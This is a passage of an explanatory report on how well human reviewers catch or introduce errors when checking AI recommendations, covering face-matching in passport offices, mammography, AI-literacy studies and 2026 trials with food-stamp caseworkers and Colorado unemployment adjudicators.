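Participants improved the work of a weak model, which earned about 3.5 on its own, by almost a point. But when they used the strongest model, the work they submitted scored one or two points lower than the model's output alone. Merali concludes that participants "actively degrade" the output of strong models, pulling it back toward their own level. If so, this cost them money, because a grade of 5 or more doubled their pay.

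The trial is weaker evidence about reviewers than that conclusion suggests. Participants wrote their own submissions with a chatbot rather than approving or changing a finished answer, and Merali collected the AI-only answers separately. Some participants may have made a good draft worse. Others may never have obtained a good draft, because they asked a narrow question or left out part of the material, and some may have stopped once the work looked good enough. Only the first group made the mistake an official makes when overriding a correct recommendation. The trial could also have missed a modest upward slope, because its participants were spread over 13 models.

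The trial shows fairly clearly that giving professionals a better model is not enough to improve the quality of their work. They did get faster, finishing in about 8 percent less time for each year of model progress. In a government office, upgrading the software could therefore shorten the queue without improving the quality of reviewed decisions, and managers would see only the shorter queue.

### From the laboratory to the office

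Random assignment provides strong evidence of how much the advice changed participants' answers, but only for the advice, people and setting tested. Several differences between the laboratory and a benefits office could change the size of the effect, or even its direction.

The largest limitation of these experiments is probably that participants had no case file to consult. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately limited their AI to facts that participants could also see, which made the comparison clean but removed the main reason for having a reviewer, which is to find facts the AI lacks. Participants could not telephone an applicant or find a second pay stub, so in this respect the experiments underestimate what a well-supported official could do. They may be more accurate for an official who has five minutes and a summary screen.

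Experimenters also need plenty of errors, so they tend to use software that makes many. If the people classifying birds corrected 80 percent of the AI's errors, they must also have changed about 6 percent of its right answers to wrong ones to finish with 90 percent accuracy. With software that is right 95 percent of the time, the same two rates would reduce accuracy to about 93 percent. Reviewers' rates would probably change as errors became rarer, but a successful pilot of human review with a mediocre system doesn't guarantee that review will improve a more accurate successor.

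The stakes were also very small. In the first bail experiment, the improvement associated with seeing the score was worth about six cents to each participant over the whole session. Half of the participants finished everything, including the tutorial and surveys, in 12 minutes or less, so they spent under 30 seconds per defendant on average. People might check more carefully when the consequences are more serious. They might also become bored and check less carefully over months of nearly identical files, but a session of 25 cases is too short to test this.

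Participants in the bail experiments estimated a defendant's risk but did not have to decide what should happen to the defendant. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, point out that many government decisions require weighing risk against other goals, so better predictions need not produce better decisions. A judge may agree that a defendant has a 40 percent chance of missing court and still think that jail would be wrong.

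Finally, no participant had a supervisor. An official may have to explain a mistaken override, but can blame the software after accepting a bad recommendation. Where managers question every automatic approval, officials would instead feel pressure to override. Interviews that Gaudeul and colleagues held with 13 of their participants suggest that such pressures matter. These professionals saw their role as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions, or the AI's, had been right.

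## Comparisons of trained and untrained reviewers

Passport fraud screening allows a direct comparison between untrained people and officials who review software's suggestions every day. Someone seeking a second passport under a false name usually has to submit a photograph of their own face, so a passport office can look for fraud by comparing each new photograph with those it already holds. Software searches the database and produces a candidate list of the faces that most resemble the applicant's, and a reviewer decides whether any of them is the applicant.

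### Finding one face among eight

*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) recreated this task with real Australian passport photographs. For each applicant, the software picked the eight closest faces from a database of more than a million. In half the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked face with a photograph from the applicant's previous passport application. Participants had to pick out the applicant or say that the applicant was not on the list.

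In the first experiment, 42 students took the test and 36 finished in time. They were right on 45.1 percent of the lists for adult applicants and 39 percent of those for children. The second experiment compared a new group of untrained people with two groups of passport staff, all of whom had 18 seconds per list.

| Group | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
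| Passport staff with limited training | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The 24 ordinary staff did no better than people with no training, even though they had worked at the passport office for an average of 8.2 years and staff in this role checked about 60 candidate lists a day. Someone who answered "not on the list" every time would have scored 50 percent, slightly more than either group, but would never have caught a fraud.

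The task is hard partly because the software is good at finding look-alikes, and a bigger database contains more of them. The applicant's own earlier photograph may also be many years old. In the first experiment, adults' two photographs were taken an average of 9.7 years apart. Some lists may have been harder than those in a real office, because the researchers inserted the earlier photographs, probably including some that the software would have missed.

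The specialists' lead of about 21 percentage points is large, but it comes from seven people whose scores varied widely. A 95 percent confidence interval calculated from their average and spread runs from about 54 to 85 percent. The lead is more believable because of a separate study. According to UNSW, the Australian university where White worked, 27 forensic face examiners were more accurate on three difficult tests than students or non-specialists attending the same professional meeting. Their advantage was greatest when they had more time to look. An agency that trains specialists but gives them a few seconds per case may therefore lose much of the benefit.

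In the candidate-list test, the specialist examiners overlooked the applicant's photograph about as often as everyone else, but they did better because they picked the wrong face less often. At the Australian office, ordinary staff checked the lists and passed suspicious cases to the examiners, who could clear an innocent applicant whom a colleague had wrongly matched. But if the first reviewer overlooked a match, the case never reached an examiner.

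Fraud is also much rarer in practice than in the experiment. White and colleagues cite an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. At that rate, a reviewer who wrongly picks a face from 10 percent of the lists for honest applicants would send about 40 of them for further checks for every fraudulent application, caught or missed. The researchers also suggest that people may miss more matches when matches are this rare.

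The experiment did not test the software deciding alone, so it cannot show whether the reviewers made its decisions worse. In a 2014 benchmark, the same company's software put a matching photograph among its top eight results about 90 percent of the time when it searched 1.6 million police mugshots. White and colleagues suggest halving such figures to estimate how well software and reviewer perform together, but this estimate is rough because their participants' scores include lists with no match to find. Face recognition software has improved considerably since then and leaves fewer matches off the list. A reviewer still has to choose among eight similar faces, though, and the wrong ones may now look even more like the applicant.

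### What "training" can mean

The examiners had more training than their colleagues, spent more of each day comparing faces, often in detail, and worked alongside other specialists who could correct them. The passport office had no formal test for choosing them, but people who were good at the work may have been more likely to stay in it. Before copying this arrangement, another agency would want to know which of these differences mattered.

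An agency that promises better-trained reviewers could mean four things. It could teach them the subject, such as facial anatomy or the rules on household income. It could teach general AI literacy, which covers what such systems do, how they fail and how to question their output. It could have reviewers practise on cases the software is known to get wrong, and show them what they missed. Or it could test people first and give the work to those who do it well. Selection is not really training, but it can make a "trained" group look better than an untrained one even if the course taught them nothing. A legal duty to train reviewers may not specify which of the four an agency should provide.

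### Courses in comparing faces

In an earlier test without face recognition software, passport officers did not match faces well despite their experience and a short training course. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) describes how 30 officers at the Sydney Passport Office compared people standing in front of them with photographs on a laptop. They accepted 14 percent of the photographs that showed someone else and rejected 6 percent of the genuine ones. The genuine photographs were days old, and the researchers had chosen the false ones from a small, varied group of students, so a real impostor could have found a closer match.

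In a second test, 27 officers compared pairs of photographs. They took much longer than 38 students but were no more accurate overall, with a small advantage in only one of the four conditions. On a standard face-matching test, officers averaged 79.2 percent, compared with 81.3 percent for the general population, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

All but three of the officers tested had taken a short course in comparing faces feature by feature. Their length of service, which averaged more than eight years, did not predict accuracy on any of the tests. The researchers attribute this to officers rarely learning whether their decisions were right. An officer who accepts an impostor gets no sign of the mistake. Benefits caseworkers' experience is also only weakly linked to their accuracy, and they too rarely learn of errors that nobody appeals.

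In *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019) reviewed 11 courses for police, passport, border and intelligence staff and tested four. Participants took face-matching tests before and after their course, and a comparison group took the same tests before and after unrelated or ineffective training.

| Course | People trained | Result |
|---|---|---|
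| Two one-hour online courses | 60 students | No improvement |
| Half-day course in person | 204 government staff | No improvement |
| Three-day course in person | 32 police officers and civilian staff | Improvement on some tests, none on realistic casework |

The results for the half-day course were between 5 and 14 times more likely if the course had no effect than if it improved accuracy, so the null result is more than a failure to detect a small benefit in a few people. Towler and colleagues also checked whether earlier training had left the staff with little more to learn, but the 99 who had never taken such a course did not improve either.

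Yet 93 percent of those who took the half-day course believed it had made them more accurate, so an agency that judged the course by feedback forms would conclude that it had worked. The course could do harm if it made staff more willing to trust their own judgment over the software's without making them more accurate, though Towler and colleagues did not test this.

The three-day course taught a simplified version of the examiners' methods. Afterwards, trainees scored 93 percent on an easier test with good photographs taken on the same day. On a test based on real police work, which paired mugshots with poorer images such as security camera frames, they scored 72 percent and the untrained comparison group scored 71 percent. The course was meant to prepare trainees for such cases, but the pictures may have been too poor for a detailed comparison of features to help.

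All 11 courses taught facial anatomy and included exercises with feedback. Fewer than half told trainees that identifying unfamiliar faces is difficult, and only two mentioned studies of how often people get it wrong. None of these tests measured the effect of the months or years of correction that examiners receive from senior colleagues. The results are therefore strong evidence against short courses in comparing faces, but they do not show that longer instruction would fail. A short course in benefits rules might still be useful because, unlike face comparison, that work has rules that people can learn in an afternoon, such as converting a two-week pay stub to a monthly figure.

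### Subject knowledge in medicine

Medical experiments provide evidence from outside government about reviewers with deeper subject knowledge. Their participants already have years of professional education and usually work from information very different from a benefits file.

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, reports the experiment with 27 radiologists that the EDPS cites. The radiologists assigned each mammogram to a standard category of suspicion after seeing a category they believed an AI had suggested. The researchers had actually chosen the suggestions, making the first ten correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results by the radiologists' level of experience. The last column of the table combines these results using the accuracy formula, for software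 that is right 70 percent of the time, as the supposed AI was on those 40 mammograms.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Overall, with software 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Inexperienced readers would therefore have made this software's results about eight points worse, while very experienced readers would have improved them by about one point. When the software's suggestion was right, the three groups were almost equally accurate. A manager who tested reviewers only on cases the software got right would see little reason to prefer the experienced ones.

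Even the very experienced readers disagreed with nearly 18 percent of the correct suggestions. If they kept accepting correct and incorrect suggestions at the same rates, and the software were right 95 percent of the time, they would be right only about 80 percent of the time. Their rates would probably change, though, and some of these "errors" are less clear-cut than a misread wage because radiologists can reasonably disagree about a category.

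The radiologists did not read the same mammograms without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging points out, so the figures cannot establish how much the wrong suggestions reduced their accuracy. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been harder. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that did include a baseline, and incorrect AI recommendations reduced diagnostic accuracy significantly below it. The paper also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree more often with incorrect AI output. A later mammography study found a possible mechanism. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, when the AI failed to mark a cancer, radiologists looked at it less often and for less time, and the share of cancers that the typical reader found fell from 71 to 39 percent.

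Differences in training seem to matter even among junior doctors. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 residents, those with the higher level of radiology training had about a tenth the odds of automation bias of those with the lower level. The size of that effect is very uncertain because the sample was so small, and the residents read written case descriptions rather than scans.

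Experts are less likely to resist bad advice when evidence appears to support it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent with a language model's help. They resisted the model's wrong answers 92 percent of the time when they thought no cited source supported the answer, but only 35 percent of the time when they thought at least one did. Apparent support also made them much more likely to adopt correct answers, so simply telling reviewers to distrust citations could lead them to reject more correct answers.

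Experts can also lose some of their advantage if they see the software's answer before forming their own judgment. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians tended to use an AI's explanation to check their own thinking, while laypeople tended to adopt the explanation as their own. But physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first.

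### Choosing people who are good at the task

Accuracy varies widely among people doing the same job, which average scores don't show. In the candidate-list experiment, individual accuracy among passport staff ranged from 20 to 85 percent. In the 2014 tests, some people made no errors, while others scored below 70 percent on tasks where guessing would give 50. White and colleagues argued that choosing staff by their ability to match faces would improve security immediately and substantially, unlike the training then in use.

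Selection works only if the test predicts performance on the job. The 2014 study gives some direct evidence that a test can do this. The researchers compared 28 officers' scores on the standard test, which showed 40 pairs of photographs for six seconds each, with their performance in the test of live applicants a week earlier. Officers who scored higher on the standard test were also better at spotting false identity photographs, with a correlation of 0.43. Scores were not linked to accuracy in accepting genuine photographs, probably because almost everyone did that well. A test with this correlation is useful for choosing among many candidates, but selectors who relied on it would often misjudge an individual.

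Other research that White and colleagues cite suggests that people score consistently when they repeat a face-matching test. Selecting reviewers by test also avoids the main problem with the short courses, because an agency observes the skill it needs instead of hoping to create it. Still, White and colleagues did not run a trial comparing the later decisions of reviewers an office chose by test with those of staff chosen in the usual way, so the size of the benefit in an actual office is an estimate.

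Selecting reviewers for ability may also help more in face matching than in most other review work. Face matching depends on a perceptual ability that varies greatly between people and does not seem to improve with practice in these jobs, whereas finding a misread pay period depends more on knowledge that most people could acquire. Selection probably has some value beyond face matching, because judges also differ in how well they overrule risk scores. A benefits agency could test applicants for review jobs with old files containing known mistakes, but it would need to check that the scores predict later accuracy, since the face-matching studies cannot establish that.

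Towler and colleagues mention two ways agencies can use strong performers without replacing everyone else. One is to combine several people's independent judgments, which substantially improves accuracy in face identification. The other is to have weaker staff work with stronger ones. Dowsett and Burton found that people who were poor at comparing faces improved on later tests after working with someone who was good at it.

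### General knowledge about AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether people who understand AI are better at knowing when to distrust it. The study included 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then usually received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, which was correct or incorrect at random, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn measured each person's background in AI by combining quiz scores with how much the person had heard about AI and their experience with it or with programming.

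People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice an estimated 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject become overconfident. If they are right, a short introduction to AI could make some reviewers trust it more than they should.

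The data do not support so strong a conclusion. The curve shows how often people changed their answers, not whether they were right to change them, and someone who ignored all advice would appear at the bottom of it. The researchers also measured people's knowledge of AI but did not assign anyone to learn about it, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Few participants knew much about AI, and only 25 answered both quiz questions correctly.

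*What is Human in Judgment?* gave the same aircraft task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 university-educated members of the public of similar age. Unlike the earlier analysis, it counted how often people followed wrong advice. After adjustment for differences between the groups, cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way. The public group did not respond to this information.

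The cadets had a considerably stronger background in AI, which their academy teaches. But once the analysis accounted for whether someone was a cadet, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice. The cadets may have followed it less often because of their military training, the academy's selection of its students or greater motivation. The public had also taken the survey three years before the cadets. The cadets rejected correct advice about as often as everyone else.

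*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan that gives a clearer idea of what AI literacy fails to prevent. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. They then diagnosed six written cases. Half of them, chosen at random, received ChatGPT's recommendations unchanged, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. Consulting the recommendations was optional, but about 70 percent of the physicians did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

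Physicians given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 percent for those given flawed ones. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points across all six cases. If the whole loss came from the three cases with flawed recommendations, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points.

Every physician in this randomized trial had taken the course, so it measured the effect of bad advice, not of training. Untrained physicians might have done even worse. The result does show that 20 hours of instruction in AI did not make it safe to give physicians faulty recommendations. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, found that adding accuracy information and a traffic-light warning to the recommendations raised scores by 7.6 points, so other measures can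 evidently help even trained physicians.

General AI literacy probably gives reviewers little knowledge of the specific case they are reviewing. Even an excellent course on language models would not have taught Ruth's reviewer that this office's software confused pay periods.

### Practice with the software's mistakes

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, describes an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper in which people supervised a simulated technical system with the help of a computer that diagnosed faults. During training, some participants saw the computer give wrong diagnoses, while others were only told that it might fail. The first group later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not check more often when the computer reported no problem.

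Bahner and colleagues then tried the reverse, with a different kind of failure. They trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. A computer raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. All the students were told that the computer could fail and that they should check it. For half of them, the computer also raised no alarm for two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter told these students which faults they had detected.

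In the main test, the computer handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard a warning, 80 percent failed to notice in time, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. When the computer missed another fault later in the test, the two groups did about equally well, apparently because the students who had only been warned had learned from one real failure. A reviewer in a benefits office may never learn this way, because an error that slips through does not set off an alarm later.

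On the last fault, the computer made a different mistake. It raised an alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis. The practice made no difference this time, and 74 percent of all students carried out the wrong repair. Most of them had not checked all the necessary information, but a fifth had seen everything that proved the diagnosis wrong and still followed the diagnosis.

Reviewers therefore need practice with each important kind of mistake. Benefits agency staff trained only on false flags might learn to question flags but not to search more carefully through unflagged files like Ruth's. Practice also cannot replace subject knowledge, as shown by the students who checked everything and still chose the wrong repair.

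These results seem to conflict with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review that concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias in novices or experts. The conflict is smaller if "prevent" means "eliminate". The results for students who only received a warning support the review's conclusion about instructions, while the other students' results show that the right practice can greatly reduce one type of error. The experiments were small and tested students soon after training. They do not show whether the effect would last through months of work with software that is nearly always right, or whether reviewers would start overriding too many correct recommendations.

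An agency needs cases with known answers to provide such practice. The intensive audits of SNAP files could supply some for benefits work. For passport offices, White and colleagues suggest inserting known matches into the candidate lists that staff check during their normal work, to measure how many they miss. Telling staff the results would give them the feedback they now lack. The office could also use the results to see which reviewers were good at the task and whether a new course had made any difference.

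## Trials with benefits workers who were shown AI suggestions

Two trials published in March 2026 studied people whose work is closer to reviewing a claim like Ruth's than the work of passport staff or doctors is. One gave food-stamp questions to caseworkers at nonprofits in Los Angeles, and the other gave old unemployment claims to Colorado officials who decide such claims.

### Forty-five questions about food stamps

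For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofits that help people apply for benefits. The caseworkers had about four years' experience on average, and all had some knowledge of CalFresh, California's version of SNAP. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions, each shown beside a card describing the client. In a few questions, the answer depended on the card. For example, an elderly client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, but a younger client with no disability cannot.

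The researchers based the questions on federal audit data about mistakes that state agencies often make, such as failing to convert income correctly to a monthly amount, which is what happened to Ruth. A language model drafted the questions, and at least two experienced SNAP auditors confirmed each answer. The researchers wanted the questions to be hard, and caseworkers said only about half of them resembled situations they met day to day.

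Thirty-one randomly chosen caseworkers answered without suggestions, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. Gosciak and colleagues had prepared these suggestions in advance. They collected right and wrong answers from real language models, then picked the most helpful right answer and the most plausible wrong one for each question. They could set the accuracy of each caseworker's chatbot at one of ten levels between 53 and 100 percent by choosing which answer to display.

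Caseworkers without a chatbot answered 49 percent of the questions correctly, compared with the 20 to 25 percent expected from blind guessing. The table shows the results for caseworkers who had a chatbot. The figures for the chatbot alone are averages calculated from the number of caseworkers at each level.

| Range of chatbot accuracy | Caseworkers | Chatbot alone | Caseworkers with chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
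| 53–73% | 26 | 63% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 87% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 98% | 76% |

Caseworkers who saw chatbot suggestions did better than unaided caseworkers at every level of chatbot quality, by 8 percentage points with the worst chatbots and 27 with the best. But they did worse than the chatbot alone at every level, and that gap grew from 6 points to about 22 as the chatbot improved.

### What wrong suggestions did

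The researchers had wrong suggestions for only 35 questions, most of them hard. The next table shows how often caseworkers answered those questions correctly.

| Questions | No suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Right suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75.0% | 29.7% | 85.4% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 22.2% | 79.1% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 13.2% | 67.7% |
| All 35 | 38.0% | 18.5% | 72.9% |

Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions. Three in four caseworkers could answer these correctly on their own, but fewer than one in three did so when shown a wrong suggestion. Many must therefore have accepted an error that they knew enough to catch, which is automation bias in the strict sense. Most caseworkers did not know the answers to the hard questions, so wrong suggestions made less difference there. More knowledge of the rules might help with hard questions, but it would not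 obviously help people who already have the knowledge and don't use it.

The figures for easy questions are less precise than they look. There were only four such questions, and the researchers classified them as easy because the unaided group had done well on them. Some of that success may have been luck, which would exaggerate the drop, but luck probably doesn't explain most of a 45-point drop.

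The answers to four questions depended on the details of the client, so these questions tested how well caseworkers attend to individual circumstances. Unaided caseworkers answered them correctly 33.1 percent of the time. Caseworkers shown a wrong suggestion did so 6.9 percent of the time, far below what guessing would achieve. Four questions are too few to establish a general rule, but the results don't support the idea that people are especially good at catching software's errors about particular clients.

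The last column of the table shows the opposite mistake, failing to follow correct suggestions. Caseworkers who saw a correct suggestion still gave a wrong answer on about 15 percent of easy questions and 32 percent of hard ones, which they knew least about.

### The net effect of the caseworkers

These results provide estimates of the two rates in the break-even condition. Across all the questions, caseworkers answered correctly 78.7 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 18.5 percent of the time when it was wrong. If each answer counts as accepting or overriding the suggestion, the false override rate *f* was about 21 percent and the correction rate *d* was about 18.5 percent.

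At those rates, caseworkers would improve on a chatbot only if it were right less than about 46 percent of the time, and every chatbot in the trial did better than that. Gosciak and colleagues also tested the real chatbot that inspired the study, built by a company called Nava, and it answered 85 percent of the questions correctly. Given 100 suggestions from such a chatbot, caseworkers would correct about 3 of the 15 wrong ones and spoil about 18 of the 85 right ones, leaving 70 correct answers. Even if they corrected all 15 wrong ones, they would still spoil about 18 right ones and finish with 82 correct answers, fewer than the chatbot's 85.

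The estimate assumes that every wrong answer given beside a right suggestion was an override, although some caseworkers may have misread the suggestion or clicked carelessly. It also assumes that the two rates don't change with the chatbot's accuracy. The questions with wrong suggestions were also harder on average, which makes *d* look worse. Using only the 35 questions that appeared with both kinds of suggestion removes most of that problem. This raises *f* to about 27 percent and lowers the break-even point to about 41 percent, so the difference in difficulty does not explain the conclusion.

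### The under-reliance plateau

Gosciak and colleagues found that caseworkers' accuracy rose with the chatbot's until the chatbot was right about 80 percent of the time, and then rose much less. They call this the "AI underreliance plateau". In the first table, the chatbot's accuracy was 11 percentage points higher in the top group than in the middle group, but the caseworkers' accuracy was only 3 points higher.

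The plateau is less certain than the name suggests. If caseworkers corrected 18.5 percent of the chatbot's wrong suggestions and answered wrongly after 21 percent of its right ones, whatever its overall quality, the formula would predict accuracies of about 57, 71 and 77 percent for the three groups. The actual figures were 57, 73 and 76 percent. An overall match is expected because the rates come from the same data, but the predictions also fit the shape of the curve. A straight line that rises more slowly than the chatbot's own accuracy would therefore explain the results almost as well as a plateau, and with only 17 caseworkers in the middle group, there is too little data to distinguish the two.

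If caseworkers' accuracy truly plateaus, an agency that paid for a more accurate chatbot would see no improvement in its staff's answers. If their accuracy follows the straight line instead, each extra percentage point of chatbot accuracy would raise theirs by a little under 0.6 points, so the upgrade would help, but more than a third of the chatbot's gain would be lost. In both cases, staff with a perfect chatbot would still get about one answer in five wrong. On the hard questions, caseworkers whose suggestions were all correct averaged 65 percent.

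Merali's trial found a similar pattern among consultants and analysts, possibly because some of them never got a good answer from the model. That explanation doesn't apply to the food-stamp trial, where every caseworker had the suggestion on screen without having to ask for it.

### Judging the chatbot

After the test, caseworkers estimated how many of the suggestions had been right. The correlation between their estimates and the truth was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The average estimate was 76 percent, which was reasonable for a mediocre chatbot but far too low for the nearly perfect ones that more than half of the caseworkers saw. Having so many caseworkers see chatbots of similar accuracy would weaken any correlation somewhat. But the chatbots ranged from no wrong suggestions to 21 wrong out of 45, and the estimates barely reflected that difference.

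Caseworkers did not adjust their behaviour either, and agreed with good and bad chatbots at rates that were not significantly different. How often a caseworker had accepted earlier suggestions was a better predictor of whether they would accept the next one than the chatbot's quality. Each caseworker seems to have had a fairly fixed habit of agreeing or disagreeing, which had little to do with the chatbot.

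Caseworkers who thought the chatbot was more accurate also scored higher, by about 2.7 points for every 10 points in their estimate. They scored higher because they were readier to agree with it, not because they judged it better. Following the suggestions more often would have raised the average score in all three groups, since even the weakest chatbots were usually more accurate than the caseworkers who used them. The same readiness to agree would lower the accuracy of someone who was more accurate than the chatbot.

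Gosciak and colleagues believe that caseworkers did not use correct suggestions because they lacked trust. The low estimates of the best chatbots' accuracy fit this explanation, but it cannot be the whole one, because the same group often trusted wrong suggestions. An office could reduce distrust by telling staff how accurate the chatbot was, but caseworkers who could not tell good suggestions from bad would then accept more of both. With a chatbot that is right 98 percent of the time, the gain in correct answers would far outweigh the added errors, but the caseworkers would add nothing as a check on the chatbot's errors.

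Caseworkers took about as long per question with a suggestion as without one (typically 37 seconds versus 38), so there is no sign that they spent extra time checking the chatbot's answer after forming their own.

### Years of experience

Experience made little difference to the scores of caseworkers who saw suggestions. Each additional year in the job was associated with a score about 0.4 points lower after adjustment for other factors, a difference well within the range of chance. Half of the caseworkers had between one and five years' experience, so the trial provides little evidence about people with twenty. People who were more familiar with the questions' subject matter tended to score higher, but this was not statistically significant among those who passed an attention check.

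A companion report by most of the same researchers, *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* (Chen, Esposito and colleagues), describes the benefits of such tools as greatest "for newer staff". Both accounts can be true, because the paper tested whether experienced caseworkers scored higher when they had a chatbot, while the report's claim is about who gained more from having one. If newer staff start lower and a chatbot raises them to their colleagues' level, experience will appear to make no difference among those who use it. That would be good for accuracy, but no group of users would stand out as better at catching the chatbot's errors.

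### How far the results apply to officials

The caseworkers helped clients with a dozen or more programs and were not government officials. A state eligibility worker has more training in SNAP and usually covers fewer programs. Such a worker would probably have scored above 49 percent alone, and might have corrected more errors and changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. The estimates of *d* and *f* therefore apply best to people who know the general area but not the particular rule, which is true of many under-trained reviewers.

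The workers were also answering questions rather than reviewing finished decisions. Like the participants in the laboratory experiments, they had no case file to consult. The researchers asked them not to look anything up, although nearly half normally used Google at work more than once a day. Nava's real chatbot quotes the relevant policy documents, but the suggestions in the trial did not. The researchers also chose the most plausible wrong answers for the incorrect suggestions. All of this made errors harder to catch, and a reviewer with the manual open could well correct a larger share of them.

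Other features of the trial probably made the chatbot look more useful than it would be in an office. Caseworkers did not have to decide what to ask it, and the correct suggestions were the most helpful ones the researchers could find. When the researchers gave Nava's chatbot open-ended versions of the questions, its accuracy fell from 85 to 76 percent.

Some caseworkers may have answered carelessly, which could inflate both kinds of mistake. An item in the middle of the test told them to choose a particular answer they would not otherwise pick, and 37 percent failed to do so. But the 79 who passed scored 76.6 percent with the best chatbots, almost the same as the whole group. On easy questions, wrong suggestions cut their accuracy from 78.7 to 23.9 percent, a steeper fall than for the whole group. Inattention therefore does not explain the main results. Gosciak and colleagues kept everyone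 in their main analysis, partly because caseworkers also have competing demands on their attention at work.

Caseworkers can also miss good advice by not asking for it. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, a summary of the companion report, describes a 14-week pilot of the real chatbot in Los Angeles in which use tended to decline. Nava PBC, the chatbot's developer, found that some staff forgot about it because they checked benefits only once or twice a month. Others felt they already knew the answer, preferred official websites or worried that its rules were out of date. The summary also reports that the chatbot improved accuracy by 40 percent on average. This seems to be a relative figure, since a rise of 21 points from a base of 49 is about 44 percent. Reading it as 40 percentage points would make the effect look almost twice as large as it was.

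### Drafting questions for unemployment claims

The Colorado trial involved government officials and real cases, but a different kind of AI output. When someone quits a job and claims unemployment benefits, an official called an adjudicator has to find out why they left. The claimant may mention unsafe conditions that the employer does not. The adjudicator then writes follow-up questions to one or both, and vague questions can lead to another round of letters or a wrong decision.

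Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, worked with the state's labor department to build a tool that drafts these questions. One language model reads the claim and suggests topics, such as an accusation that the claimant fell asleep on a night shift. The adjudicator chooses among the topics or types other instructions, and a second model writes the questions. The adjudicator can then edit, delete or add questions. The researchers used versions of Llama 3 8B, a model small enough to run inside the department's own secure system, where claimants' data had to stay. They trained it on questions written by adjudicators whom managers considered among the most experienced. Much more capable models now exist, so the results are weak evidence about the best drafts AI could produce.

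Eight adjudicators tested the tool on 200 past claims, working through about ten a week. Each adjudicator alternated between a week with the tool and a week without it, with the first week's condition chosen at random. This crossover design let the researchers compare each person's work with and without the tool. If the eight had instead been split into two fixed groups, one unusually good adjudicator could have decided the result. Each claim also went to four adjudicators, two using the tool and two working without it, so the researchers could compare drafts written for the same claim.

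To measure quality, six people from the department's quality assurance team and senior management compared pairs of drafts for the same claim and chose the better one to send. They did not know whether a person, the model or both had written each draft. The pairs also included drafts the model had written alone and the questions the department had sent when it first handled the claim.

| Comparison | Pairs | What the raters preferred |
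|---|---|---|
| Adjudicator with tool, or adjudicator alone | 750 | No clear preference (*p* = 0.37) |
| Model alone, or original questions | 90 | Model 54%, original 31%, equal 14% (*p* = 0.1) |
| Adjudicator alone in the trial, or original questions | 105 | Adjudicator 56%, original 26% (*p* = 0.001) |
| Adjudicator with tool, or model alone | 202 | Adjudicator with tool (*p* < 0.001) |

The *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference. The main result, in the first row, is that the tool did not noticeably improve the quality of the adjudicators' questions, though with so few people the trial could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

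The tool did not save much time either. Adjudicators finished a draft four seconds sooner on average, a difference that could easily be chance. The tool seemed to speed up some already quick claims, but on complicated ones adjudicators used the time saved for editing. Their questionnaires also grew from 3.8 questions to 4.3, giving claimants more to answer. They contacted the claimant or employer in 87 percent of cases with or without the tool, so it did not lead them to send letters they would otherwise have skipped.

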